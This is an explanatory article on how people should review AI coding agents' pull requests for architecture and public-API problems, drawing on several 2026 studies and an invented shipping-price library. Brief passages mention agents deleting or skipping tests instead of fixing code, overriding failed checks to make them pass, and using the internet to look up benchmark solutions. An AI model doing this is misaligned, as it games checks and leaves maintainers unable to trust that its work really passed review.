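# Human review checklists for AI-written changes to software architecture and public APIs

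## How code changes are reviewed, and why architecture and public APIs are special

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the main copy of the code. Most software teams do this, and until recently both the author and the reviewer were people. Now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs tests and submits the result with little human help.

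Reviewers can leave many checks to machines. Tests show whether a function returns the right number, and compilers reject incompatible pieces of code. But machines are much worse at judging changes to a system's architecture (how its parts fit together) and its public API (what outside code may rely on). A bad decision about either can pass every test and still take months to undo later. Checklists for human review of agents' work therefore concentrate on these decisions.

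### One pull request, from task to merge

In an invented example, a small team maintains `parcel`, a free Python library that calculates shipping prices and that a few hundred online shops have built into their software. A maintainer files an issue, an entry in the project's task list, reporting that customers with a negotiated discount are seeing the full price. The project keeps its code on GitHub, so the maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent.

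The agent searches the repository (the project's files and their history), writes a plan, and edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work. Every step ends in a commit, a saved and labelled set of edits, which people can inspect in the logs, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The changes then go into a pull request, which submits them for checks and approval before they join the main code. GitHub explains in its instructions for the agent that assigning it an issue always produces a pull request, and that the agent requests a review when it finishes.

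Next, tests, compilers, linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code) and comparison tools run automatically on every pull request. An agent's pull request is handled slightly differently from a colleague's. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot's pull request opens as a draft, and the project's automated workflows wait until someone clicks a button to run them. A person must approve the merge, and it can't be the developer who gave the agent the task, so the product in effect treats that developer as the change's author. These are one product's defaults, but many agents run on a developer's own machine and submit under the developer's name, and in those cases only the project's own rules can require a second reader.

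In `parcel`, all the checks pass. A second maintainer opens the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and leaves comments, which the agent answers with further commits. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) lists three decisions a reviewer can make: accept, reject, or rework, which starts another round. This reviewer accepts the change, someone merges the branch, and the discounts work.

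But the diff also contained two things nobody had asked for. To look up the discount, the agent wrote a new function, `get_discount(customer_id)`, and added it to the list of names that the library offers to outside code. It also put the function's database query directly into the pricing code. Both work fine, so a reviewer who checks only whether the diff fixes the issue will approve them.

### What counts as architecture, and what counts as public API

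A system's architecture is how it is divided into parts, which parts may depend on which, and where data and responsibilities sit. `parcel` has a `pricing` folder for the arithmetic, a `storage` folder for database access, and a `web` folder for handling requests. The team wants `pricing` never to import (load and use) `storage`, so that anyone can test or reuse the price rules without setting up a database. The code that calls `pricing` should look up the discount first and pass it in as a number, so the agent's query violates this design.

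Real projects have rules like this one. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 of them from context files, the plain-text instructions that developers leave in a repository for coding agents. One forbids code in a project's `core` folder from importing anything in its `adapters` folder. But much architectural knowledge is never written down. Human newcomers pick it up over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues, while an agent starts each session with no memory of the project and has only the code and the context file.

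The public API (application programming interface) consists of the functions, types, endpoints, formats and behaviour that code outside the project may rely on. In `parcel`, the main item is `quote(weight, country)`, which returns a price in euros. Nearly everything else is private, so the maintainers can rewrite it whenever they like.

A breaking change is one that can make existing users' code fail or behave differently. If `quote` starts to require a third argument, the customer's ID, every shop's existing call crashes. If it starts to return cents instead of euros, nothing crashes, but the shops charge a hundred times too much for shipping. The second case is worse because the shops first learn of the problem when a customer complains.

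### Why an added function is cheap to merge and costly to remove

Maintainers warn their users about such changes through version numbers. The usual convention is semantic versioning, originally written by Tom Preston-Werner and now specified in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. A project first declares its public API, then numbers each release MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. A compatible bug fix raises the third number, a compatible addition raises the second, and an incompatible change raises the first. A shop that needs something introduced in version 2.4.0 can therefore set its installer to accept any version from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0, and reasonably expect those upgrades to be safe.

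`parcel` is at version 2.3.1. Under this scheme, adding `get_discount` makes the next release 2.4.0. The addition doesn't break any shop's code, and it takes only one approval.

Three months later the team wants to support discounts of a flat amount as well as percentages. `get_discount` returns a single percentage, so it's in the way. The team can't quietly edit version 2.4.0, since the convention forbids any modification of a published release. Instead it has to:

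1. update the documentation and put out a release, say 2.5.0, that marks the function as deprecated (still working, but due for removal);
2. keep the function working in the meantime;
3. remove it in 3.0.0.

Shops that call the function must rewrite that code, and the rest still have to find out whether 3.0.0 affects them. Shops that stay below 3.0.0 will miss later fixes unless the team maintains two versions at once. All this work results from one line in a list of exported names, which was part of a pull request about something else.

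While a project's major version is zero, anything may change at any time. A function whose only callers are in the same repository isn't public in this sense, because one pull request can change the function and its callers together. A reviewer needs to know whether either case applies before worrying that a change will break callers.

Users also rely on behaviour that the project has not declared. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on large-scale changes to the company's code, kept seeing even the simplest library changes cause failures in distant systems. He observed that, with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, including its speed and ordering, whatever its documentation promises. Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law. The blogger tom1299 (2022), in *Hyrum's Law*, retells an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. A hash-based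 set, a common way to store items, guarantees no particular order, but if an API returns its elements in the same order every time, users may come to assume that order.

Suppose a function in `parcel` lists the available carriers, the post office has always happened to come first, and a shop uses the first entry as its default. An agent asked to speed up the library switches to a different data structure, which changes the order and puts a courier first. The tests pass because they compare only the carriers' names, not their order, and the shop starts sending everything by courier.

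Taken literally, Hyrum's law would make nearly every change a breaking change, and no project could work under that rule. Someone has to judge how many users a library has and what they probably depend on, but nobody has a complete list of an open-source library's users.

### Why a misplaced dependency spreads

No outside users depend on the agent's other addition, the database query in the pricing code, but the problems it causes inside the project grow over time. The next developer or agent who needs a customer's address in `pricing` finds a database call already there and adds another. Ten calls later, nobody can run the price rules without a database, and restoring the original separation means rewriting ten pieces of code and their tests, whereas removing the first call would have taken a few minutes.

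There is decent evidence that misplaced dependencies tend to persist. When Ghimire and Damian checked their 184 rules against the code, they confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. They also cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later. An agent working in such code gets conflicting guidance, because the written rule forbids a kind of import that appears in the code it learns from.

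It is a plausible inference that agents copy existing violations, but nobody has measured how often they do, including Ghimire and Damian. New violations of any kind were rare in their data, with 14 across 7,480 commits. Even without copying, the persistence of existing violations is reason enough to catch a bad dependency before the merge.

### From inspections to pull requests

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published the classic method for reviewing code. A Fagan inspection was formal, with assigned roles including a moderator who ran the session. Participants studied the material beforehand, met to go through it together, and used checklists of the kinds of errors to look for.

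It was thorough and slow. As teams spread across sites and took up agile methods, which favour short cycles of work, they moved to what researchers call modern code review. Davila and Nunes's survey of 139 papers describes this practice as flexible, asynchronous and dependent on tools such as GitHub's pull requests. Reviewers look at small changes, early and often. The aims of review have also broadened. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer and shared ownership of the code alongside finding defects.

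Modern code review has no strict guidelines, so checklists became optional, and by default each reviewer decides what to look for. That works tolerably when the reviewer knows the system and has time to think, but less well now that, as Newman and colleagues report, AI can write code faster than people can review it. They also surveyed developers at a large software company and found that 71% felt their own reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Tools help reviewers least with these concerns, which is a fair argument for writing the review questions down again.

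### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist is a fixed list of questions that a reviewer must answer about a change. A rubric is a checklist that also defines good, weak and blocking answers to each question.

"Does this change add anything to the public API?" is a checklist question. The reviewer of the `parcel` change could truthfully answer "yes, one function" and approve it. With a rubric, the reviewer might instead rate the answer as good if the pull request names the outside users who need the function, weak if the addition is deliberate but nobody has said who it's for, and blocking if the function became public as a side effect of another task. `get_discount` would not pass under that rubric.

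*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out a detailed rubric in a neighbouring area. Developers at AI companies would explain their work to independent auditors, who would grade the developers' understanding as a pass, conditional pass or failure. To pass, a team would need at least one person who can adequately answer any given question about architecture, implementation or process, and a single critical gap would be enough to fail. The proposal hasn't had a real-world trial, and the paper describes its grading rubrics as immature. It also recommends that auditors compare notes periodically to keep grades consistent across teams. A software team with a review rubric will need to do the same, while a plain checklist mostly avoids that work but gives vaguer answers.

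### How common agent-written changes are

In the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17.2% of the pull requests submitted to open-source repositories at 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. When repositories with more core contributors are given more weight, the share rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% two quarters later. The share was nearly the same in a broader and more recent sample, although AI developers might well be early adopters. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, found a public sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 newest public pull requests on GitHub, in data as of December 1.

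These figures are lower bounds on AI involvement, because many agents leave no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 28,154 commits by looking up the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Also searching commit messages for Claude Code's signature raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. But a trace only proves that an AI took part. Some of the marked pull requests are largely a person's work, so the share of changes that an agent wrote from start to finish could be below 17%.

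The share is far higher inside AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Maintainers of mature software with many outside users also accept agents' changes. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that the main repository of .NET, a programming platform that many companies build on, had received 878 pull requests from Copilot's agent in ten months, and that its maintainers had merged 535 of them.

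## What goes wrong in changes that pass their tests

A maintainer usually opens an agent's pull request after the project's tests have passed. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. A test suite therefore covers the situations its writers thought of, on the systems where they ran it, and checks only how the code behaves.

Projects also have requirements about how code does its job. A team may want certain errors passed up to the caller, or want developers to reuse an existing function instead of writing a similar one. These requirements are called design constraints, and reviewers enforce many of them from memory.

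### The Django patch that passed its tests twice

Django, a Python framework for building websites, supports several database systems, including PostgreSQL. One of its long-running issues concerned duplicate database results. A contributor tried to fix it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicates. The patch passed every test, and the maintainers quickly accepted it. Developers then noticed that `distinct()` didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, and they reverted the patch.

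The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When someone submitted a new pull request, several developers compared three solutions in the review thread, discussed where each would fail, and chose a different database feature, `Exists()`.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and describes what happened when Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, was given the same issue. The agent also used `distinct()`, which Django's developers had rejected years before, and its patch also passed every test. The tests came from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that grades agents' patches for real GitHub issues by running tests on them, so the patch counted as a solution.

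A test could have caught this mistake, but only if someone had suspected a problem on PostgreSQL and run the right query there. Other design mistakes don't show up in any test of a program's behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and print every warning in the program through it. For multi-line warnings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream, `std::cerr`.

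Today the output is identical either way. But if the team later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the others will still appear on the screen. The project's maintainer had listed this as grounds for refusing the merge.

Tests that an agent writes for its own changes can also leave gaps. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code and reports that in most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also pass on the old, slow version. That makes some sense, because a speed fix shouldn't change the code's output. Such tests can show that the code still works, but not that it got faster.

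### How often patches break design constraints

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, to count such cases. It covers 495 issues from six open-source projects, including Django and the automation tool Ansible, and links them to 1,787 design constraints from past code reviews.

A language model read old review threads six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion with its reason. The system compared the code before and after the comment to see whether the author had adopted the suggestion, and merged suggestions about the same problem into one constraint. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 of the resulting 10,885 constraints and judged 90.4% valid. Annotators then reviewed 2,458 proposed links between an issue and a constraint, and kept the 1,787 that were relevant and specific enough to check.

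One of these constraints concerns Django's `lock()` function, which reserves a file for one process at a time. The function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error raised when another process already holds the lock. Agents instead caught `OSError`, a much broader class of errors, so the function could treat an unrelated error as a sign that the file was locked.

The researchers ran the project's tests on every patch and had three language models vote on each constraint. A patch could satisfy it, violate it, or fall outside its scope. The results, rounded to whole percentages, were:

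| Agent and model | Issue set | Passed the tests | Satisfied every constraint that applied | Violated at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | harder | 13% | 42% | 40% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | harder | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | harder | 30% | 39% | 41% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | harder | 43% | 50% | 37% |
| Lingxi v1.5, Kimi K2 | easier | 70% | 33% | 43% |
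| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | easier | 74% | 39% | 37% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | easier | 77% | 43% | 36% |

The remaining 13% to 24% of patches fell outside the scope of all their constraints. The violation rate is fairer to quote than the satisfaction rate of 33% to 50%, which counts these patches as failures.

Knowing that a patch passed its tests gives a reviewer almost no information about whether it respects the project's design. Violation rates in the table stay nearly constant even though pass rates vary almost sixfold. Yu and colleagues tested the relationship within each agent's results using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It never exceeded 0.12, and none of the associations was statistically significant. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches on the harder set, 53% of those that passed the tests satisfied their constraints,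 compared with 48% of those that failed.

Agents evidently violate constraints partly because they don't know them, but for the models tested this was the smaller part of the problem. When the researchers gave each agent the constraints relevant to its issue and asked it to revise its patch, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37% to 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 40% to 35%. No model got below 30%, and most passed fewer tests after revising.

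### Can a language model judge design?

All of these violation rates depend on the votes of three models. At least two of them gave the same verdict in 95% of cases, but similar models can make the same mistake. A more useful check came from two developers, who reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them.

The judges were wrong, or at least contestable, about a fifth of the time. Even if every disagreement was a false report of a violation, the violation rate would fall from around 40% to around 20%, which is still a lot of patches. Random errors would also make any real link between passing tests and respecting the design harder to detect, so the near-zero association is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Errors on this scale could hide a modest link, but probably not a strong one.

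A bigger gap in SWE-Shield is the lack of a human baseline, so readers can't tell whether agents violate constraints more often than people do. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches developers had approved also break the constraints, but they give no rate.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from real review comments, but keeps only requirements that a program can test, so the judging doesn't need a language model. One such requirement came from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor had added a feature by changing a public data format, and a reviewer objected that this would break existing users' code and suggested an optional parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another can check that code written for the old format still runs.

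The researchers planted bugs in 75 Python projects to create 303 repair tasks. Each task included a constraint on the repair, with one set of tests for the bug and another for the constraint. The researchers confirmed that every task had a natural fix that passed only the bug's tests and a better one that passed both sets. Four models produced 644 repairs that fixed the bug, but 221 of these (34%) broke the constraint, even though the agent had received it in writing.

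The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, broke the constraint in 30% of its working repairs when it was given the constraint's text and in 45% when it wasn't. Providing the text helped more than it did in SWE-Shield, perhaps because the model is newer or because testable requirements are easier to follow. GPT-5.5 did worst when a fix had to cover more than the reported failure or properly release resources such as open files. It did best when a fix had to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

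These percentages show that the gap between passing tests and acceptable code exists independently of the SWE-Shield judges, and that many design constraints can become tests once somebody has stated them. They don't estimate how often agents break constraints in ordinary work, because He and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a tempting wrong fix.

### What maintainers said about patches that passed

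For a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason.

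METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from agents, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written patches on second review.

METR treated this as the ceiling and scaled the agents' results to match, so that a raw acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. After scaling, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before scaling. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

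Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't properly fix the issue at all, despite passing the tests.

The reasons patches were rejected changed as models improved. The acceptance rate stayed almost the same from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

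The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, which matters as much as the 24-point gap, especially for anyone designing a review process. They rated those patches as about 90% of the way to being ready, on average, so many of their refusals were presumably over finishing touches. One reviewer's refusal is weak evidence that a change is bad. If such a panel accepts 68% of an agent's patches, the agent is doing as well as the projects' own contributors did.

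The study put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR also helped the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise an old merged change or an AI's style. The study provides little evidence about architecture, since the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) used changes of more than 500 lines, but covered only 18 tasks and relied on METR's own staff as reviewers.

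### Newer models on a similar test

The five models in METR's study were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by having maintainers review patches from current models.

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the `LOG_WARNING()` task. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created the benchmark and cites METR's findings as a motivation. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified in advance what they would require before merging. Tests and scripts check some of these criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later revision, which also gives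 zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for example to look up the solution.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports October results for newer models. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%.

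So current models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for on hard tasks. How far they would fall short on METR's easier tasks is unknown. FrontierCode's scores also don't separate wrong behaviour from poor design, have no human baseline, and come from a company that sells a coding agent.

### What happens over many changes

The evidence so far concerns single patches, which can't show how a poor structural decision spreads as later code builds on it.

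*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on extending their own code. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and then adds requirements in stages, 196 in all. The instructions specify what the program must do and leave its internal design to the agent. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files. Then the tool must handle JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, then apply automatic fixes, and finally support three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a lot of code to rewrite.

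The main structural measure is called erosion. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every `if` or loop. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. A program might have one 100-line function of complexity 12 (weight 120) and ten 25-line functions of complexity 3 (weight 15 each). Its erosion would be 120/270, or 44%.

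Erosion rose in 77% of the runs across 15 models. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It copied the same pair of branches for each of seven options when a small helper function would have been enough. Redundant and duplicated code, measured separately, increased in 75.5% of runs. No model passed all the tests for any problem from start to finish, and GPT-5.5, the best model, fully passed only 14.8% of stages.

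Prompts telling the agents to avoid bad habits generally made the code cleaner at the start, but it then got worse at about the same rate as without them. With such a prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in the repositories, and it rose over time in only 53% of the repositories. The comparison is rough because a stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit in a repository may change a few lines. The repositories also had maintainers who could refuse or clean up bad code, and the benchmark had nobody in that role.

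### The contrary evidence from real projects

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examines whether architecture generally gets worse in projects that adopt coding agents. It covers 151 open-source Java projects, of which 74 had visible signs of coding agents, such as instruction files written for them, and 77 were similar projects without such signs. The study compares how the two groups changed over the same period, using monthly snapshots from six months before adoption to six months after.

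Larsen and Moghaddam counted architectural smells, which are dependency patterns that tend to make a program hard to maintain. The most common by far is the dependency cycle, in which parts depend on each other in a loop. After adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison projects, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the amount of code rose by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but they warn against reading that as an improvement, because the code grew while the number of smells stayed about the same.

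The result is only partly reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from about 8% fewer to 11% more, so a moderate increase remains possible. The analysis also lost 16% of the matched projects, many because they were so large that the tool ran out of memory.

More importantly, smells are different from violations of a project's own design. An agent that makes `parcel`'s pricing code depend on storage breaks the team's rule, but it creates no cycle unless storage also depends on pricing, so the smell count might not change. Ghimire and Damian found a few new violations of this kind, in 0.29% of agent-assisted commits and 0.16% of other commits. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

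Revert rates don't suggest a general decline either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed about 26,000 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of those written by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. But these agents date from late 2024 to mid-2025, and people may have given different agents different kinds of work. Ninety days is also too short for a problem like the one with `get_discount` to surface.

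### What could reconcile the two findings

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because erosion concerns the inside of functions and architectural smells concern the connections between parts. A main function can grow to 240 lines without adding a connection. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within each part while respecting the boundaries between them. They point to an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, where code complexity rose by 41%. They present their explanation as untested, but measuring function complexity in the same 151 Java projects would test it.

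The circumstances also differ. The Java projects were established and had a structure that agents could imitate, while the agents in SlopCodeBench started with an empty folder. In the Java projects, people presumably still wrote much of the code and reviewed at least some of the agents' work. Larsen and Moghaddam didn't measure review, so their data can't show whether it kept the smell count flat.

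Six months may also be too short to show effects on architecture, and Larsen and Moghaddam recommend looking again after a year or more. Until then, they see no case for stricter architectural safeguards, only for monitoring. Their advice seems right for a project's overall level of smells, but it doesn't help with individual changes that break an unwritten rule or add an unwanted function to a public API, because neither study would detect them.

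### Which problems tests, tools and people can find

The table below groups the problems from these studies and the `parcel` example by what can find them. An API comparison tool compares two versions of a public API and reports the differences.

| Problem | Tests | Other automated checks | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested feature gives wrong results | Yes, for the cases they cover | Rarely | Sometimes; METR's maintainers found failures that tests had missed |
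| Code fails in a setting the tests don't cover, such as Django on PostgreSQL | Only if the team adds that setting | Rarely | Yes, if they know the setting |
| Code catches too many kinds of error, as in `lock()` | Only with a test that triggers the other errors | Only the crudest cases | Yes, if they know what the caller needs |
| Existing calls to the public API stop working | Yes, if tests use the old form and the agent leaves them alone | Yes, for many changes, with an API comparison tool | Yes, and must decide whether the break is worth it |
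| Undocumented behaviour changes, such as the order of a list | Only if a test happens to fix that behaviour | Rarely | Sometimes, though nobody knows what every user relies on |
| The public API gains a function nobody needs, such as `get_discount` | No | An API comparison tool can report the addition, but not whether anyone needs it | Yes |
| One part depends on another that it shouldn't | No | Yes, once someone has written the rule down | Yes, including unwritten rules |
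| Parts depend on each other in a cycle | Rarely | Yes | With difficulty, since a diff shows only part of the cycle |
| Complexity piles up in a few functions | No | Yes, by measuring it | Yes, though each step may look harmless |
| Code works today but relies on a hidden assumption, as with `LOG_WARNING()` | No | Only with a purpose-built rule or a language model as judge | Yes, if they think about future changes |
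| A speed fix doesn't make the code faster | Rarely; many such tests also pass on the slow version | Yes, with a realistic benchmark | Only by measuring |
| The change includes work nobody asked for | No | Partly, with limits on files and size | Yes |

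## What to check automatically before a person looks

If a program can answer a question reliably, the question doesn't belong on a human checklist. The program checks every pull request the same way, and reviewers who don't have to confirm routine points have more attention for the ones that need judgement. In its guidance on reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub recommends running tests and static analysis (which examines code without running it) first, then asking whether the change solves the right problem and fits the project's architecture.

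Many review questions mix a fact with a judgement, and it helps to check the fact automatically first. GitHub warns reviewers to watch for tests that an agent deleted or skipped instead of fixing the code. A script can list the deleted and skipped tests in each pull request, so a person only has to decide whether removing or skipping them was right. A script can also confirm that a newly added package exists and has an acceptable licence, but a person has to decide whether the project should depend on it.

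### How an API comparison tool works

One API comparison tool, cargo-semver-checks, is for the programming language Rust, whose users call their packages crates. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the public surface of both versions. Rust's documentation generator already lists every item that outside code can use, so the tool reads that list for the old version and the new one.
2. It matches the items, looking for each old item under the same path, the name by which outside code imports it. A renamed function counts as missing, because existing callers still use the old name.
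3. It classifies the differences. Each check is a query for one kind of break, such as a removed function. The Rust Project puts the current number of checks at 245.
4. It compares the result with the version number. The check fails if the new number promises compatibility and the tool has found a break.

In a demonstration at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, the new version of a small crate was missing one public function. The tool ran 58 checks in about a hundredth of a second, and one of them, `function_missing`, failed.

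Some checks catch breaking changes that a person could easily overlook in a diff. Suppose a Rust version of `parcel` defined two delivery speeds, `Standard` and `Express`, and a shop's code handled each by name. Unless `parcel` had marked the list as open to additions, adding `Overnight` would stop the shop's code from compiling because it would no longer cover every option. Another check detects types that programs can no longer share between threads (parallel streams of work). A new private field can cause this without visibly changing the type's public definition.

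*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks Python diffs for breaking changes. It uses the diff to rebuild the code before and after each edit, parses both versions, and looks for 17 patterns of breaking change. Two reviewers checked 94 of its reports and judged 96% and 94% of them correct. But the tool works from fragments of code, so it can misclassify a nested function as public. `parcel` could avoid that problem by comparing its full list of exported names.

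A comparison tool for `parcel` would give these results:

| Change since version 2.3.1 | Difference in the public surface | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `quote` requires a customer ID | A new required argument | Breaking, so the next release must be 3.0.0 |
| The library exports `get_discount` | A new function | Compatible, so 2.4.0 is enough |
| `quote` returns cents instead of euros | None | No report |
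| The list of carriers comes back in a different order | None | No report |

### How often releases break their public API

Maintainers get compatibility wrong often enough to justify an automatic check, whoever wrote the code. In *CratesBump*, Hassnain (2026) ran cargo-semver-checks on a random sample of Rust releases and read the code behind every reported break. At least 15 of the 101 minor releases the tool could check (14.9%) and 9 of the 103 patch releases (8.7%) broke the public API, although their version numbers indicated compatibility. In 20 of these 24 cases, ordinary code that used the crate would stop compiling.

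The rate for minor releases mostly describes young crates, since 92 of the 101 had a major version of zero. Semantic versioning allows breaking changes at that stage. But Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats an upgrade from 0.4.5 to 0.4.6 as safe by default, so a breaking change can still reach users.

Popular crates seem to have violations less often. *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) describes a scan of 14,389 releases of the 1,000 most-downloaded crates, which found violations in 173 of the crates. According to Hassnain, 3.2% of the releases in that scan had violations, compared with 11.8% in the newer sample. The 2023 scan also used an earlier version of the tool and confirmed each break with code that failed, and Hassnain did not test which difference explains the gap.

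Hassnain also cites a study of Go in which 28.6% of upgrades that should have been compatible broke the API. Estimates for Java packages vary widely. One study found a breaking change in about a third of releases, and another found that 83.4% of upgrades followed the versioning rules.

False alarms are common enough to need a procedure. Of the 31 releases that the tool flagged in Hassnain's sample, 24 contained real breaks, six had breaks unlikely to matter to anyone, and one had no break. The Rust Project plans to build the tool into Cargo and let a maintainer explicitly override a failed check. The same arrangement is sensible for pull requests, provided that only a person can override the check. Otherwise, an agent whose task is to make all the checks pass could override a failure instead of fixing the break.

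A team also needs to know when the check didn't run. The tool couldn't examine 145 of Hassnain's 450 sampled releases, either because it can't read the crate's type or because the old code no longer built. The results page should show "could not check" separately from "passed".

Finally, someone has to choose which two versions to compare. The Rust Project's *Standard library semantic versioning breakage check* compares the commit being merged with the one before it, which shows a reviewer what the change does. For choosing the version number, the right baseline is the last published release. If `parcel`'s maintainers merged `get_discount` last week but haven't released it, deleting it today breaks nobody's code, but a commit-by-commit comparison would report a break.

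### What API comparison misses

Even the signature checks miss some breaking changes. In an example the Rust Project gave in early 2025, changing a function's parameter from text to a whole number breaks existing calls, but cargo-semver-checks doesn't report it. Hassnain, using a version from late 2026, still lists most type changes among those the tool misses. One remedy that takes little work is to keep a small program that calls every public function in the old way, and to compile it against each new version.

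Comparing public surfaces also misses changes in behaviour, which is a larger gap. If `quote` starts returning cents but keeps the same name and arguments, the two surfaces are identical. Hassnain cites Sembid, a Java tool that looks for behaviour changes and found two to four times as many APIs with behaviour breaks as with signature breaks. If other languages are similar, a comparison that finds no differences rules out only the smaller share of the risk. Tests and a reviewer who knows what users depend on have to cover the rest.

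The comparison also can't show whether an addition such as `get_discount` is wise. But the tool already extracts a list of public items, which the team can save as a file in the repository and require every pull request to keep current. The new function then appears in the diff as an added line in a file that rarely changes. The team can remove "Did the public API change?" from the checklist, and the reviewer can spend the time asking who needs the function.

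### Architecture rules and import checkers

An architecture rule is a written rule about structure that a program can check. Most such rules say which parts of a system may import which. For `parcel`, a rule file in an invented format might read:

```
pricing must not import storage
pricing must not import web
only storage may import sqlite3

known exceptions:
  pricing/old_rates.py imports storage  (remove before 3.0.0)
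```

`sqlite3` is a Python module for working with a small database. The third rule matters because an agent could query the database directly, without importing the team's `storage` folder.

An import checker enforces the rules in the file. It reads the import statements in every source file, works out which folder or outside package each one refers to, and reports any import that a rule forbids. The second step is the difficult one because projects use abbreviations, relative paths and build settings that change what a name refers to.

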